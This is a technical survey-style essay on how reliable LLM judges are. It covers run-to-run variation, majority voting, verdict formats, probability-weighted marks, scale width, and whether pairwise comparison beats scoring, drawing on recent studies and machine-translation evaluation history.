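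Closely matched models can still switch ranks between runs. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 0.396 and 0.393 on AlpacaEval, and Gemini, as the judge, reversed their order in four of ten runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, the top three models differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking, because the texts are so close. This is reassuring for someone ranking ten models over hundreds of messages, but less so for someone who wants to know which of two replies is closer to Nadia's message.

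### Comparing marks with choices

Changing a mark from 4 to 3 is a different kind of error from reversing a choice. Suppose a judge gives reply A a 4 and reply C a 3. If C's mark stays the same on the next run and A gets a 5, A is still ahead. If A gets a 3, the two are tied, and only a lower mark would reverse the order. Comparing the number of changed marks with the number of changed choices would therefore make scoring look less consistent than it is. It would also make a 100-point scale look less consistent than a five-point scale because it has more marks to move between.

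A fairer comparison converts the marks into an order and counts how often that order changes. Ayyagari did this with marks out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge saw only a question and an answer. These are the percentages of cases in which two runs disagreed, counting a change between a win and a tie:

| Judge | Choices, Arena-Hard | Choices, AlpacaEval | Order from marks, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
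| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

For every judge, the order from marks changed between runs more often than the choices did, but the two columns cover different questions and different pairs of answers. Every choice involved an older GPT-4 model, which many of the candidates may have beaten easily, while the order from marks covered every pair of candidates. Gemini's marks averaged 9.58 out of 10, so it probably gave many pairs equal marks. The table is weak evidence that choices are steadier.

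*The Coin Flip Judge?* used both protocols on the same answers. It doesn't report how often repeated marking changed the order of the answers, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The average gap between two answers' mean marks was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. A single mark had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points between runs, so the difference between two marks had a standard deviation of about 0.60 × √2 = 0.85.

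If the variation is normally distributed and every question has the average gap, a single pair of marks would contradict the order of the means about 41% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 34% for GPT-4.1-mini. The corresponding figures for choices were 13% and 14%. Real questions have unequal gaps, and whole-number marks often tie, so the true figures for marks could be quite different. Still, like Ayyagari's table, the estimate suggests that on close pairs a single choice is more repeatable than the order of two single marks.

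No published study seems to have repeated both protocols on the same items with a reference. TwinVoice has the right materials but judged each imitation only once with each protocol. A suitable test would give a judge Nadia's message and have it choose among the four replies ten times and score each reply ten times. The experimenter could then count how often the choice and the top-scoring reply each changed. The options would have to stay in the same order to keep position bias out of the result.

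### What repeated runs can correct

Suppose a judge's verdict on a pair of replies is right 70% of the time, and its errors on different runs are independent. The majority of three runs is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

This works only because the errors are random. If the judge is wrong on the same 30% of pairs every time, perhaps because it prefers a formal tone, the majority repeats the error. Real judges probably have both kinds of error:

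| Source of the errors | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random on every pair | 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| Always wrong on 20% of pairs, right 87.5% of the time on the rest | 70% | 76.6% | 79.9% |
| Always wrong on 30% of pairs, always right on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Voting can lower accuracy. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on a pair, the majority of three independent runs is right 35.2% of the time.

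Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that most errors do repeat. On SummaC, they compared verdicts with human labels using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three | Sampling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
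| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The DeepSeek judge started at almost the same level as the worked example. If its errors had been independent, it would have risen to about 78%, but it gained only 2.5 points.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off harms accuracy, but their evidence is weak. All three losses are under a point, and none is clearly larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. It is safer to conclude that turning sampling off makes a judge's answers more consistent but not more accurate, and that voting improves accuracy slightly but takes three times the compute.

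The number of runs needed also depends on what they are supposed to recover. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the judge's own 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure agreement with the judge's majority verdict, which may be wrong.

#### Precision without accuracy

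Sunkavalli's essay study separated precision from accuracy in a plan registered before data collection. Each judge marked every Brazilian essay three times at temperature 0.7, without a reference. The study split the variation in the marks into its sources, which makes it possible to calculate what averaging would achieve. The sizes below are standard deviations in points out of 1,000:

| Why marks for the same essay differ | One run | Average of three runs |
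| --- | --- | --- |
| Some judges are stricter overall | 64 | 64 |
| Judges disagree about particular essays or topics | 61 | 61 |
| The same judge varies between runs | 43 | 25 |
| All three together | 98 | 92 |

Even unlimited runs would reduce the total only to 88 points. Lowering the temperature has a similar limit. Sampling caused 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, but reducing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed no judge's average mark by more than nine points.

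The most consistent judges weren't the most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met Sunkavalli's standard for repeatable marks with a single run, but its three-run averages had the largest error against the human marks, 243 points. Nova 2 Lite needed two runs to meet the standard and had an error of 165, tied for the smallest. Repeated runs gave a more precise estimate of the mark Sonnet 4.6 would award, but that mark was on average 189 points below the human one. The human marks came from online practice platforms and contain errors, but the English essays support the same conclusion. On three of the four essay sets, a second trained marker came closer to the first than any judge's three-run average did.

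In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found the same separation in a smaller study. Two judges scored 300 answers by GPT-2, a small and very old model, on a scale from 0 to 100, and scored each answer three times. The judges had a rubric but no reference.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same mark in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human mark | 0.275 | 0.340 |
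| Average distance from human mark | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human mark | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama gave the same mark across runs more often, but its marks were further from the human marks on every measure. The nine human raters' marks had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. Averaging the three runs could hardly have helped, because so few marks changed between them.

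If a reference is wrong, every repeated run uses the same wrong reference, so voting across runs won't remove its effect. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions. Giving the models an official solution brought their marks closer to the human ones, and giving them a false solution moved their marks further away. However, the false solutions left the order of the answers largely intact, so someone who needed only a ranking would have been affected much less.

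#### More runs, more judges or more items

Adding a different judge can expose errors that rerunning the same one would repeat. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 answers at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, which is meant to make random choices repeatable. Faithfulness, scored from 0 to 1, checks an answer against its source text rather than a reference. The average standard deviation of an answer's faithfulness score was 0.043 between runs and 0.100 between three different judges. On other measures, scores varied up to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. Averaging several judges won't remove a bias they all share, but their disagreement shows where the choice of judge matters.

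For comparing models, judging more items is usually better than judging the same items again. If someone can make 300 calls to estimate the average mark for a large collection of essays, and marks vary as much as they did in Sunkavalli's study, marking 300 essays once gives a standard error of about 8 points, treating the essays as independent. Marking 100 essays three times gives about 14, because marks vary far more between essays than between repeated runs on the same essay.

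Ayyagari's leaderboards show the same thing. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate once the calculation allowed for a different sample of prompts. Removing all run-to-run variation would not have reduced that number. Across the other judges and benchmarks, it would have separated at most one more pair.

Repetition is still useful when there are no more items to add, or when the verdict on a single reply matters. An experimenter could run every item twice and add runs only where the verdicts differ. That would miss some unstable items, since a judge that is right 70% of the time on an item gives the same verdict twice 58% of the time.

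## How the form of the answer changes the judgement

A judge may answer with a letter, a mark, a paragraph of reasons or a set of labelled fields. The form can change the answer because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. If x is the prompt, e an explanation and v a verdict, a judge that explains first draws e from P(e | x) and then v from P(v | x, e), so a different explanation could have led to a different verdict. A judge that gives its verdict first draws v from P(v | x) and then e from P(e | x, v), so the explanation can't have shaped the verdict.

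Asking the model to write something after its verdict can still affect the verdict, because the instruction is part of x. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives an example from question answering. A model filled in a form with two fields, and then the same form with a third field at the end for its confidence. On questions from outside its usual domain, it answered 65.4% correctly without the confidence field and 60.4% with it.

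Reasoning models such as GPT-5 generate a chain of reasoning, r, before the visible answer. The verdict then comes from P(v | x, r) even if it is the first visible word, so the order of the visible parts should matter less, and TwinVoice's verdict-first choice prompt may have done little harm. The visible explanation is still separate from r and may leave out whatever determined the verdict.

### A bare letter

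A single letter is the answer that takes the least compute to generate. A program can let the judge write freely and search the text for its verdict, or it can look only at the first token and choose the permitted letter with the higher probability. The second method always returns a verdict, even when the judge's most likely output would have begun "Let's compare the two".

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two methods on five small open-weight judges, without a reference and with built-in reasoning turned off. The judges were instructed to answer with exactly one character. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always began with a verdict, but the three Qwen3 judges did not on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs.

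The researchers pooled 924 such pairs and swapped the order of the responses. The verdict flipped on 89.7% of the pairs when the program forced a choice at the first token, and on 47.5% when it let the judge write before choosing. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, the program recorded a win for whichever response came first. Much of the position bias measured with the forced choice therefore came from how the program read the verdict. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs.

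The choice of labels also affected how often Qwen3-8B began with a verdict. It did so on 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 67.6% when they were 1 and 2. Judges sometimes opened with one letter but concluded in favour of the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs depending on the judge. All five judges have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Villuri and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models because those don't expose the necessary probabilities.

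### JSON, free text and unread answers

JSON is a text format with named fields, which a program can read without searching through prose. It mainly prevents parsing failures, in which the judge reaches a verdict but the program can't find it, rather than errors of judgement.

In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text answers contained no readable verdict. The judge compared two responses without a reference and gave its verdict last, and some answers hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching it. Ayyagari attributes the length to the model repeating itself, probably because the experiment allowed it very little built-in reasoning. Switching to a fixed JSON layout, with the explanation still before the verdict, cut the failures to about zero. The 24% therefore reflects one configuration and shouldn't count as Gemini's error rate.

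An experimenter's treatment of unread answers can decide which format looks better. Suppose a judge using free text gives an unreadable answer 24% of the time and is right on 90% of the rest, while the same judge using JSON is always readable and right 85% of the time:

| Treatment of unread answers | Free text | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as errors | 68.4% | 85% |
| Count as ties worth half | 80.4% | 85% |
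| Leave out | 90% | 85% |

The last row measures the quality of the judgements only if the cases with unreadable answers are no harder to judge than the others. Reporting both the share of readable answers and the accuracy on them distinguishes unreadable answers from wrong judgements.

How strictly the program reads the answer also matters. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran twelve judges without a reference on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Only 76.9% of outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more flexible program recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) gave 37 models a short formatting test and dropped those that produced valid JSON less than 90% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket, so the researchers loosened their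 program to keep it in the study. Most models could put a verdict in double brackets or include JSON somewhere in their answer, but few reliably returned only JSON, and many didn't reliably put the verdict at the end when told to.

JSON seems to have little effect on the judgement. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tried 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings on pairs of chat responses, again without a reference. The finding is based on how often each option appeared among the 100 combinations that agreed best with people. The seven models date from 2024, and the researchers warn that reasoning models may behave differently.

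A larger gain comes from Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*. Their judges assessed the sequence of software tools that an AI agent chose to call, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria. The researchers compared these marks with those of a program that knew the correct sequence. Agreement on a criterion is 1 minus the difference between the two marks, so a 0.5 where the program gives 1 earns half credit. These are the gains from a structured JSON prompt over a free-form one, with the correct sequence in the prompt as a reference:

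| Judge and agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B judging Llama 3.3 70B | between +4.8 and +6.5 points at every level | (same range) | (same range) |
| QwQ-32B judging SmolLM3-3B | +3.9 | +2.4 | −0.8 |

The structured prompt also had a separate rubric for each criterion, so the gain may come from clearer instructions rather than JSON. The second row shows that the gain doesn't occur with every judge and task. Both judges are open-weight models, and Verma and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with the commercial judges in their study.

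### Explanations before and after the verdict

Asking the judge for reasons before its verdict should help when it has something to work out, such as whether two differently worded dates match. It can also make the verdict worse, because any mistake in the reasons becomes part of the text from which the judge predicts its verdict.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three otherwise identical prompts. One asked for an explanation before the verdict, one asked for it afterwards, and one left it blank. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether medical and scientific answers met each item of a rubric, without seeing a reference answer. Verdict-first prompts had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They also made the judges accept more items than explanation-first prompts did, both rightly and wrongly, so part of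 the difference is in how strict the judges were. The judges' verdicts were most repeatable when the explanation was left blank.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a majority of three stronger models, not with people. Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train other models, and verdict-first judging gave the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the 3-billion-parameter judge. They suggest that a weak judge writes poor critiques and then follows them, which would explain why the larger judge gained less.

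*PRIMEAPE* has human labels and stronger judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts (first better, second better, tie), with unreadable verdicts counted as errors. When judges assessed all five criteria in one prompt, asking for an explanation before each verdict raised macro-F1 by an average of 1.4 points across the twelve judges. Nearly all of this gain came from more verdicts being readable. The three judges with the most unreadable answers gained 7.0 points on average, as their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The other nine must then have lost about half a point on average, since (12 × 1.4 − 3 × 7.0)/9 ≈ −0.5, and six of them did worse with explanations.

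Salinas and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation reduced agreement with people. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* removed the explanation that normally came first, most judges contradicted themselves more on its easy set. On the hard set, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or became slightly more consistent. Explaining first may therefore make a judge more consistent without making it agree more with people.

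Built-in reasoning made almost no difference in *AgentJudgeBench*. Verma and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with its reasoning on and off in 24 conditions, half with a reference, and agreement never changed by more than 0.3 points. But checking a list of tool calls against the correct list takes little reasoning, so the result may not hold for a judge weighing Nadia's reasons against her style.

A good explanation is also poor evidence that a verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people a sample of judges' explanations without the texts being compared and asked which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers chose the judge's verdict for 87% of the explanations and the human one for only 2%. An experimenter can learn the judge's stated criterion from an explanation, but checking whether the judge applied it well requires comparing its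 verdicts with people's.

### The most probable mark and the mean

Before a judge writes a mark, it assigns a probability to every possible mark. The usual procedure keeps the most probable one, the mode, and throws the rest away. The alternative is to weight each mark k by its probability p(k) and take the mean, Σ k·p(k). Suppose a judge scores three new imitations of Nadia from 1 to 5:

| Imitation | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most probable mark | Mean |
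| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.85 |
| J | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.30 |
| K | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 | 5 | 3.55 |

The mean for J is 0.10 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.40 × 5 = 4.30. Ranking by the most probable mark ties H with J, although the judge's probabilities favour J. It also puts K first, although the judge gives K a higher probability of a 2 or a 3 than of a 5. Ranking by the mean puts K last, but it assumes that the steps between marks are equal, which a rubric doesn't guarantee.

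A yes-or-no verdict also loses information if the program keeps only the more probable word. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the probability of yes by dividing the total probability of all tokens that mean yes by the total for all tokens that mean yes or no. Two replies with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.98 would both get a yes, but the probabilities show that the judge's confidence was higher for the second.

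*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the mean with the mode, using GPT-4o and three open-weight judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges scored or compared two responses without a reference, and accuracy was how often they favoured the response people preferred. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Scoring on a 1-to-9 scale without written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 88.0% on RewardBench with the mean and 84.0% with the mode.

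Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. The mode gave both responses the same score on 17% of pairs, and each tie earned half credit. The mean picked the right response on 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, with ties on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. An experimenter who only needs an average over many replies would gain much less from using the mean than one who has to pick the best of a few.

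Probabilities also help when a judge compares two texts in both orders. If it picks A with a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the verdicts conflict and the usual rule records a tie, but the average probability of 0.625 favours A. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that allowed ties, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

#### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

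Suppose a judge marking reply A mentions the missing sister in 40% of its explanations and then gives a 3 with probability 0.95. In the other 60%, it focuses on the matching suggestion of Sunday and gives a 4 with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 goes to the other mark in each case. Over all explanations, the probability of a 4 is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the mean mark is 3.59. But after any one explanation, the mean is either 3.05 or 3.95. The uncertainty remains, but it now lies in which explanation the judge writes, and a single run can't show it.

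The study found this narrowing on RewardBench, where the standard deviation of GPT-4o's marks on the 1-to-9 scale was equivalent to about 0.8 marks without written reasoning and 0.3 with it. When the researchers used the mean for scoring, accuracy was better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning mainly harmed the small judges. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. But small judges that had to name the better response without giving marks usually did much worse when they couldn't reason first.

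These are 2024 models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a current reasoning model. One obstacle is that some models don't provide token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) could get them for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but got none from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it used. Even when probabilities are available, a program must find the token that gives the mark. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which read marks from judges of images and text, had to skip digits in phrases such as "Step 2" and assume a tiny probability for any mark outside the top 20.

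Averaging the marks from several full runs avoids both problems and includes the variation between explanations. In the example, single marks have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.16. This requires ten calls instead of one.

Even the full set of probabilities may leave out information the model has computed. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a classifier applied to the judges' internal activity matched the preference labels on 75.6% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 62.6% for the judges' written verdicts. The gap was only about three points on JudgeBench, where the judges were near chance. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it isn't available for most commercial judges.

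### The width of the scale

A wider scale lets a judge make finer distinctions between two replies, but the judge may not use the extra marks as people do. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models and 12 people rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could give fractions on all three scales. The models ran without built-in reasoning.

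The researchers measured absolute agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater is stricter than another. The strict judge in the first section, who marked every reply one point too low, would get 0.77 on this measure despite a perfect rank correlation. Across all items, the models' average score agreed best with the people's average score on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale. The best scale varied between tasks, and each task had only 25 items, so the result only supports 0 to 5 as a starting point.

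One of the six tasks, STS-B, asks how similar two sentences are, which is close to judging a candidate against a reference. After Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range, a model's scores on STS-B differed little from one scale to another, while its scores on open-ended chat answers and summaries differed much more. The width of the scale may therefore matter less when the judge has a specific text to compare with.

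More levels didn't help GPT-4o in the study of means and modes either. Increasing the scale from 9 marks to 99 lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7% with the most probable mark (the mode) and from 88.0% to 86.7% with the mean. The mode also produced slightly more ties on the wider scale. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before comparing two responses, it scored 74.2% on RewardBench with a plain choice between them, 73.2% with a tie option added, and 70.0% with five degrees of preference.

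Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each rubric item with marks from 0 to 10. The marks produced fewer tied totals in all eight settings, which made them more useful for training. They were also more repeatable in seven of the eight, but the measure is biased towards them, because a change from 7 to 8 lowers agreement by a tenth of a point and a change from true to false lowers it by a whole point. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with marks in all four of its settings.

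In their search, Salinas and colleagues found that the best format was for the judge to see both responses in one prompt and give each a mark from 0 to 10. This beat a single letter, degrees of preference, a number between 0 and 1, and an average over five criteria. They found the choice of format almost as important as the choice of model, especially for small judges.

### One criterion at a time

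A rubric that separates content, reasoning and style can go into one prompt or be split into three. Separate prompts remove any effect of criteria order and seem to make the marks more independent, but they don't reliably improve the verdicts.

In *PRIMEAPE*, putting the five criteria in separate prompts lowered the average macro-F1 by only 0.2 points when judges gave bare verdicts. When judges also gave explanations, it lowered the average by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. The explanations in separate prompts averaged about 65 words instead of 33, but didn't consistently match people's reasons better. They covered slightly more of those reasons and contradicted them less, but less of their content was supported by those reasons. Within separate prompts, adding explanations hurt verdicts on truthfulness most, by 4.6 points. A judge with only one criterion to discuss may find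 reasons to prefer one response where people see a tie, though Mikhailov and colleagues didn't test this.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with true-or-false rubric items, each with an explanation. Putting all the items in one prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B accepted more items when they shared a prompt, especially those early or in the middle of the list, while GPT-OSS-20B's judgements changed much less. The difference in tasks could explain the conflict. Zhang's judges checked whether one answer met specific requirements, while *PRIMEAPE*'s compared two answers on broad qualities.

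Neither study gave the judge a reference. For imitations of Nadia, "does the reply decline?" resembles one of Zhang's items, while "which reply sounds more like her?" resembles one of *PRIMEAPE*'s criteria. An experimenter could reasonably ask the first question on its own and the second alongside other broad questions, then check both against a sample of human judgements.

### Lists written directly or through pairs

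A judge can rank several replies by writing the order straight away, or it can first write out which reply wins each pair and then the list. GPT-4o did both in the study of means and modes, without a reference. The table shows the percentage of pairs it put in the right order, using the answers as written:

| Source of the ranking | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pairwise verdicts themselves | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.8 |
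| List written after the pairwise verdicts | 82.2 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| List written directly | 86.1 | 69.9 | 86.8 |

The direct list was the most accurate on all three sets. The Nectar column is weak evidence because its labels came from separate comparisons by GPT-4o, but the other two sets have independent labels. The intermediate verdicts probably lowered accuracy in the same way that written reasoning did. The judge made each one quickly, in a single order and without explanation, and then had to base the final list on them.

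Direct lists were the more accurate method but also the most prone to position bias. This can happen if a judge ranks well in most cases but is swayed by position in close ones. Using probabilities instead of the written order left accuracy about the same but made the judge's confidence more realistic. On MT-Bench, the mean squared error of its predictions fell from 0.168 to 0.133.

The bias may be smaller in newer judges, since GPT-5.2 showed little preference for any position when it ranked five responses in the earlier study. With an older or untested judge, asking for the direct list several times, with the responses in a different order each time, would keep the better accuracy and average out much of the bias.

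## Is comparing easier than scoring?

The usual argument for ranking is that judging which of two replies is closer to Nadia's message is easier than deciding what mark one of them deserves. A judge needs a stable scale to give reply A a 4, and it may not have one, but it only has to detect a difference to prefer A to C. A strict judge is strict with both replies, so the strictness cancels out. Each comparison should then provide more usable information than a mark does.

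Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, trace the method to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people consider different crimes. In his account, an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, and these impressions vary normally around an average. The probability of preferring A to C is

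P(A over C) = Φ((a − c)/√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂))

Here a and c are the average impressions of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. When σ₁ = σ₂ and r = 0, this is the signal-detection formula for two options. The Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same but uses a logistic curve.

The law turns choices into distances on a scale, but it doesn't imply that choices are more accurate than marks. Suppose A's average impression is one unit above C's and both standard deviations are 1. If the impressions are independent, the judge prefers A 76% of the time. If the judge instead wrote each impression down as an exact mark, A would get the higher mark 76% of the time as well. For comparing to do better, something else has to differ:

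| Situation | Standard deviation of the difference | A comes out ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent impressions, either protocol | 1.41 | 76% |
| Side by side, with r = 0.5 | 1 | 84% |
| Separate marks, on a scale that drifts between calls with a standard deviation of 1 | 2 | 69% |

The second row could occur if a judge weights tone heavily on one run and does so for both replies. The third row describes a judge without a stable scale. Rounding may give comparisons another advantage, because a judge can detect a small difference between two replies and still give both a 4.

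### How stable the scale is

People's standards drift over an afternoon of marking. A fixed version of a model has no memory of the last essay it marked, so this argument for comparing applies less to model judges. In Sunkavalli's essay study, one judge's marks for the same essay varied less between runs than overall strictness varied between judges, and a new model version could shift the average even more. A model's scale seems fairly steady until someone replaces the model, but it may be very different from a person's.

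*SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, describes an extreme case from a Polish professional exam. A judge model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, which served as a kind of reference. It gave three machine-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examiners had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. Comparing the rulings wouldn't have exposed the problem, since even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that all three had failed.

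### What cancels

Comparing two texts cancels out a judge's overall severity, but so does scoring both and subtracting one score from the other. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) saw this when they used GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score how well retrieved documents supported answers. The two judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the main system designs in the same order.

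Subtraction doesn't remove a judge's harshness towards one particular system, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's towards Claude Opus 5. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this limits a single judge:

ceiling = V₁/(V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the real differences between systems, and V₂ is the variance from judges' disagreements about particular systems. If V₁ is 4 and V₂ is 1, the ceiling on one judge's reliability is 0.8, however many items it scores.

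Nine judges scored the outputs of about 42 systems from 0 to 5 with a general rubric and no reference. In a smaller test, four judges compared the outputs of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o-mini, judging each pair in both orders.

| Protocol | Ceiling for one judge |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring, all nine judges | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Scoring, six current judges | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Comparing | 0.99 |
| Comparing, without the 2023 systems | 0.95 to 0.97 |

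Much of the large gap in the first and third rows disappears with current judges. The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. The comparison figures also come from only 9 to 12 systems. For the set without 2023 systems, the confidence interval extends down to 0.82, below three of the four ceilings for scoring with current judges.

Judges may agree more when comparing partly because comparing discards information. Suppose one judge would give a system 3.5 and another would give it 4.5, while both would give its opponent a 2. Their scores for the system differ by a full point, but both record a win. Comparing also introduces position bias. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, and showing both orders was necessary to remove that advantage.

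### How much one comparison tells

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, while a score on a five-point scale carries up to 2.3. In practice, a judge may use so few of the five scores that the choice carries more information. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested this with 403 pairs of responses in which only one response used what was known about the user appropriately. The judges saw the user's history but no reference response.

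When the judges scored each response from 1 to 5, they put the right one ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and put the wrong one ahead in only about 1%. Their scores were therefore rarely wrong but often uninformative. When they compared the responses directly, they were right 89.0% of the time. If the direct comparisons were also right wherever the scores were, they must have been right on about 72% of the tied pairs. In the earlier study of means and modes, GPT-4o's average over score probabilities resolved the same share of ties correctly, so a judge may well have the information to separate two responses even when it scores them equally.

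Some pairs also make for more informative comparisons than others. In a simulation and on two sets of texts rated by people, *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that well-separated pairs contribute much more to an accurate ranking than close pairs do. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, neither judge gave one set of answers significantly higher marks overall, yet both kept picking winners, and many pairs with almost equal marks had high flip rates. Forcing a choice on such a pair produces a result that looks more decisive than a tie but provides no more information.

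Even a reliable judge needs many comparisons. Anand calculated that with 30 items and one judge, two systems' win rates against the same opponent must differ by about 19 percentage points before the difference is clear. With 805 items, they must still differ by about 10 points.

### Two decades of translation evaluation

Machine translation provides the longest test of the argument on people. WMT, an annual campaign that compares translation systems, asked raters in 2006 to mark fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) on five-point scales. In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues added a task in which raters ranked several translations of the same sentence. The raters had a reference translation to look at. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, the report on that year's campaign, gives these kappas between raters:

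| Judgement | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Adequacy mark | 0.226 |
| Fluency mark | 0.250 |
| Order implied by the fluency marks | 0.281 |
| Order implied by the adequacy marks | 0.307 |
| Direct ranking | 0.373 |

The first two rows exaggerate the advantage of ranking, because this kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement even if both raters prefer the same translation. Converting the marks into rankings closes about a quarter of the gap for fluency and just over half for adequacy. Direct ranking still produces higher agreement, though none of these values is high.

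WMT used ranking for about a decade, tried direct assessment alongside it in 2016, and made direct assessment the main method in 2017. In the original form of direct assessment, a rater sees one translation and a reference, and uses a slider from 0 to 100 to mark how well the translation expresses the reference's meaning. The organisers then subtract each rater's average from their marks and divide by that rater's standard deviation, which removes most differences in severity between raters. They also include deliberately damaged translations to identify careless raters.

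Direct assessment had practical advantages over ranking. A ranking doesn't show how good the best system is, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly as more systems enter. A single direct-assessment mark isn't very informative, but according to Song and colleagues, the method is reliable when each item gets 15 or more judgements. Scoring returned because averaging and standardising made up for noisy marks, not because anyone had shown that a single mark was easier to give.

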